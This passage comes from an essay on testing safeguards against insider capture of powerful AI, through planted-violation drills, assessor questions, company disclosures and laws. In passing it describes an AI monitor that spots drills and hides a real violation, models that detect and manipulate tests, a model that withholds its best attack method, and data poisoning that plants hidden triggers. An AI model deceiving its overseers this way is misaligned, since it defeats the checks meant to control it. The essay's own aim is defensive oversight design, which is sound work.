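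The essay also treats the choice as one between a few people having powerful AI and a great many having it, but outsiders can oversee the group without having the AI themselves. Legislators, auditors and courts can learn who controls a system, what it has been trained to do and how its owners use it, while access to the weights and the most dangerous capabilities stays restricted. The writer might object that constant scrutiny would make the group feel insecure and so behave worse. Outsiders could reduce that fear by promising members a fair hearing and a safe retirement if they give up control, but this offer is credible only while outsiders still have some power over the group.

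## Testing an arrangement before relying on it

Directors, regulators and auditors usually learn about a safeguard from documents, which may stay the same even when the safeguard is switched off. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed it earlier.

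The gap had nothing to do with capture, but the company would have found it within a week if someone had sent a forbidden test question through every channel each Monday. A controlling group can similarly test its own safeguards by having one member deliberately break a rule in a harmless way and watching what the other members do.

### Planting harmless violations

Airports have tested their screeners with fake threats for years. Software inserts fake images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Undercover testers also carry mock weapons through checkpoints, and in 2015 the press reported that American screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests.

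Forethought recommends something similar for AI projects. A red team (staff who play the attacker) would try to get access to models that have no safeguards and to insert secret loyalties into models, in as realistic a setting as possible. Banerjee and Aarne want American intelligence agencies to attack AI companies' infrastructure in exercises, while private security companies try to poison the models. Neither proposal would test whether a few powerful people would act against one of their own. The drills below extend these ideas to do that, and nobody appears to have tried them.

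All the members first agree to hold drills and decide what the drills may touch. A small team that answers to an outside body then picks the dates and methods without telling them. Before each drill, the team writes a sealed description of exactly which files and accounts it will use, and puts the hash of that description in the shared log. It publishes the description afterwards. The team can't hide the drills that went badly, because anyone can count the hashes. A member caught copying the real weights can't claim it was a drill, because no sealed description will match. Everyone has to treat an alarm as real until the response is complete and the team reveals the description.

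A drill can imitate most of the steps toward capture without doing any damage:

- Someone copies a decoy file of random numbers that has the same size and label as the model weights. Anthropic (2026) still has on its website a plan from October 2024 to use fake weights as bait for intruders.
- Someone starts an unapproved fine-tuning run on a small model that nobody will use, and gives it a harmless quirk, such as praising lighthouses.
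- Someone adds a few hundred bad examples to a copy of the training data. A few hundred is a realistic number, since Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters.
- An approver receives a request in which the destination of a file differs from the one in the plan.

The closest precedent in AI is a test of auditors described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

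The most important drills use the name of the most senior member. An engineer might receive a message that appears to come from the chief executive, asking them to send a copy of the decoy file by morning and keep the request quiet. The chief executive would agree to this beforehand but not be told the dates. Many engineers would phone the chief executive to check, which protects against an impostor but not against a chief executive who really sent the order. In some drills, the chief executive should therefore know the plan and confirm the request. The engineer passes by refusing or by telling the other members. If a chief executive accepts drills for everyone else but won't allow their own name to be used, that is also useful information for an assessor.

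The team should test whether the members notice the violation, time how long they take to agree and cut off access, and count the drill as a failure if a real violation would have become irreversible before access was cut off.

### What a clean record proves

If the members miss a fraction m of all violations and the drills are independent, the chance that they catch all n planted violations is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, they would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time.

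Statisticians often ask for 95% confidence. Here that means finding the miss rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time, and treating it as the worst rate that the record leaves plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 drills this gives 9.5%, and for 60 it gives 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a good approximation. The table also shows the limit when the members miss one violation.

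| Planted violations | Highest plausible miss rate if members catch all | Highest plausible miss rate if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

One miss in 60 drills is slightly better evidence that an arrangement detects violations than no misses in 30. If an assessor insists on a perfect record, the team running the drills may run fewer of them or plant only easy violations.

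An overall figure can also obscure the case that matters most. Suppose three of the 30 drills used the chief executive's name and the members caught all three. The miss rate for orders from the chief executive could still be as high as 63%. To bring that limit down to 10%, the group would need about 30 drills in the chief executive's name alone. Records also go out of date as staff leave and engineers replace the monitoring software, so a clean record from three years ago may not apply to the current safeguard.

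A check that finds nothing is hard to interpret if nobody planted anything for it to find. Anthropic used AI to review a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the review found nothing that the company's other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. That decision may have been sensible, but the published explanation does not mention planted examples, which would have helped distinguish clean data from a weak review.

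### Someone who knows how the drills work

These figures apply only if a real violation resembles the planted ones, and a plotter will try to avoid that. Suppose there are 20 ways to get the weights out of a datacenter, 300 drills use 18 of them, and the members catch every attempt. The miss rate appears to be below 1%, but a plotter who chooses one of the other two ways might succeed every time.

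Members of a controlling group are well placed to know which ways around the safeguards the drills don't test, since they approved the drills' rules and may have helped design the safeguards. Even an outside team's plans can leak. In June 2003 guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, did better in a mock attack than computer simulations had predicted. The Department of Energy's inspector general later found that two of the guards had seen the simulations beforehand, and concluded that the results were unreliable.

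An AI monitor might also recognise a drill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. A monitor that secretly served one member could gain more of the other members' trust by reporting every planted violation, while ignoring the real one.

The drill team can narrow the gap by looking for new methods instead of repeating old ones. It could pay outsiders for each new way around the log, or use AI to search for them. Anthropic tried something like this on its filters for biological weapons, comparing an automated attacker with people who had competed for rewards. Anthropic reports that the automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days each time, while the people had needed weeks or months. The AI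 that attacks a controlling group's safeguards should come from another developer, because the project's own model might withhold the best method.

Drills can't simulate every plot. Stalin, for example, gained power through appointments that broke no rules, so a tester would have had no violation to imitate. Drills also can't reproduce the fear of confronting a colleague who is really about to win. A good record in drills is necessary, but it is stronger evidence that the arrangement will catch careless or hurried violations than that it will catch patient ones.

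### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can learn a lot in a few days by asking for demonstrations. The table's last column lists answers that sound reassuring but prove little.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Can any one person switch off the log? | The administrator with the most permissions tries to do it while the assessor watches | A policy that forbids it |
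| Does the log cover the most senior member? | That member asks the AI a question the assessor has made up, and another member finds it in the log | A statement that the company logs everyone |
| Who can change the rules? | The equipment rejects a change that is one approval short | An organisation chart |
| When did someone last refuse an approval? | The request, the reason for refusing, and what has happened to the refuser since | The total number of approvals |
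| What could the others do tomorrow if one member defected? | A timed rehearsal in which they cancel that member's access and keep the AI running | Legal advice that they may remove a member |
| Who chose the assessor? | A contract that no single member can end | The name of a respected firm |

On the first question, the assessor should also ask who sets the administrators' pay and who could replace them, because someone who can dismiss administrators may be able to get them to use their access on that person's behalf, without having their passwords.

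Counting refusals is a quick way to check whether approvers read what they sign. If one request in fifty deserves refusal, the chance that 200 in a row all deserve approval is less than 2%. So if the members have approved 200 in a row, either their requests are unusually good or the second signer is approving out of habit. The assessor could find out which by planting a few bad requests.

The question about defection matters most, because a group that can't act gains little from the rest of the list. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. An assessor at such a company could ask the most important engineers, privately and one at a time, whose instructions they would follow if the chief executive and the board disagreed. The assessor should also ask whoever runs the datacenters. If AI does most of the work, the assessor needs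 to see the rehearsal, because interviews won't reveal whose orders the AI follows.

The answers also depend on each other. A log that nobody can switch off gives little protection if one member can change the rule for what it records. A single bad answer should therefore count for more than several good ones, and an assessor should be wary of any report that averages the answers into a score.

### What AI companies state about their own leaders

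In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of the AI systems that companies use internally "appears absent". Companies have since published more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies deal mainly with outside thieves, dangerous customers and AI that misbehaves.

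Anthropic has published the most direct statement about leaders. Its policy recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should have controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's rules for using its models. The controls should also account for the possibility that an insider secretly modifies a model. But the recommendation is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February version that introduced it, explains that the company cannot commit on its own to following such recommendations.

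By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have complete central records of all its critical AI development, and AI that searches them for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. The public description does not specify who may read the records, whether directors can search them without asking management, or who could switch them off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has already extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, though a member attempting capture would do so deliberately.

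Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an AI's output came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal AI traffic, and the signatures have exposed one rare, harmless fault. A controlling group could use such a system to back up the fingerprint check on its approved model.

Anthropic's plans of October 2024 included multi-party authorization for access to model weights, under which an employee would give a reason and get a colleague's approval before receiving temporary access. In May 2025 the company announced that such access now required authorization from two people. That month it also changed its policy and stopped claiming that its security standard covered sophisticated insiders. The change was candid, but it means that Anthropic's published standard included no promise of protection against the people who matter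 most for capture.

Under the February policy, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer make the final judgment on each Risk Report, the company's regular account of the dangers of its models. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, which gives people other than the chief executive some control over who checks the company. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company can still change the policy whenever it likes, so the policy ultimately rests on trust.

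OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less that is relevant to capture. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that several people had to approve access to storage holding model weights. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal group advises on dangerous models, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The board can demand information and reverse that decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised twice in 2025, calls for stronger protection of the weights as models become more dangerous, and relies on internal councils to approve the company's response. Neither framework sets out technical limits on what an executive could do alone.

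The table sorts the public record by how much an assessor could rely on it.

| Safeguard | What companies state | What an outsider has checked | What they have not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party authorization for model weights | Anthropic and OpenAI say they require it | No test results appear to be public | Whether the chief executive can waive it, and how often approvers refuse |
| Logging of internal use | Anthropic monitors most use of agents and plans complete records by January 2027 | Outside reviewers may comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports, but no test of the logs appears to be public | Who can read the logs or switch them off |
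| Limits on executives | Anthropic recommends them for the industry, and OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions | Nothing appears to be public | Whether any equipment would refuse an executive's order |
| Changes to the safety policy | Anthropic's board approves them | Anthropic promises a roughly yearly outside review of its procedures | Whether the board has ever turned down a proposed change |

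The outside review in the last row will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the board received every Risk Report on time without learning whether the chief executive could copy the weights.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a list of every alarm on the weights would help a thief. Anthropic says it removes such details from the public version of its safety goals, while all full-time employees, the board and the Trust can read the full version. This internal transparency reaches more people than a five-member log would, but it covers the company's plans, not what its leaders do with the AI. Officials can also struggle to get answers. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic did not fully answer questions about security incidents in 2026, including which of its internal systems a compromised model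 could reach.

Public documents therefore clearly answer only one of the assessment's four main questions, and only at some companies, where they show that the board can change the rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether one person could switch off a log, when an approver last refused a request, or what the directors could do the morning after a defection. The safeguards may be better than the documents suggest, and an assessor with access to the company could find out in a week.

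### What laws require and what Congress might add

No law in force appears to require a company's leaders to make their use of AI visible to each other, though some laws require parts of such an arrangement.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from both insiders and outsiders. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

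The law also requires these companies to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to pass the reports on to officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses one of those people, the company does not have to send it to that person. This is one of the few rules anywhere that address the problem of leaders reading complaints about themselves. Similarly, Anthropic's February policy lets employees go to a board member to report the conduct of the officer in charge of the policy, but it has no such rule for the chief executive.

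Senate Bill 53 does not require an independent audit, a second person's approval or a log that directors can read. It also defines catastrophic risk by mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, so a quiet capture might not count until much later.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. An accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for companies to plan for insider threats. It is less clear how far such laws cover AI that a company never releases. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use, but a company with something to hide would read it to exclude internal use.

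Congress is considering going further. On 19 November 2026, three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, penalise violations and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

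Evaluators on the premises could answer most of the assessor's questions. They could watch an administrator try to switch off the log, look up a chief executive's session, and run drills in that executive's name without asking permission each time. The draft would help guard against capture only if the final text let evaluators examine leaders' use of the AI as well as the models, because an evaluator who tests whether a model can design a virus may never see who has been giving it orders.

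Two weaker forms of outside access may arrive first. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could fund them and protect their independence. Both kinds of evaluator would depend partly on the company they inspect and have few established methods to follow. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework published by OpenAI because its audits relied on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Tests with planted violations would be a fairly easy place to start, since they need no new science.

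The SAFE AI Act might come late. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Human staff would then begin to lose leverage.

Government evaluators would also be poor judges of a group that includes their superiors. The bill would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. If the president or a cabinet member belonged to the controlling group, evaluators would be reporting that person's violations to that person's subordinates. The final text could address this by having evaluators send their findings to the department and to congressional leaders of both parties at the same time, and by letting either party's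 leaders order a drill.
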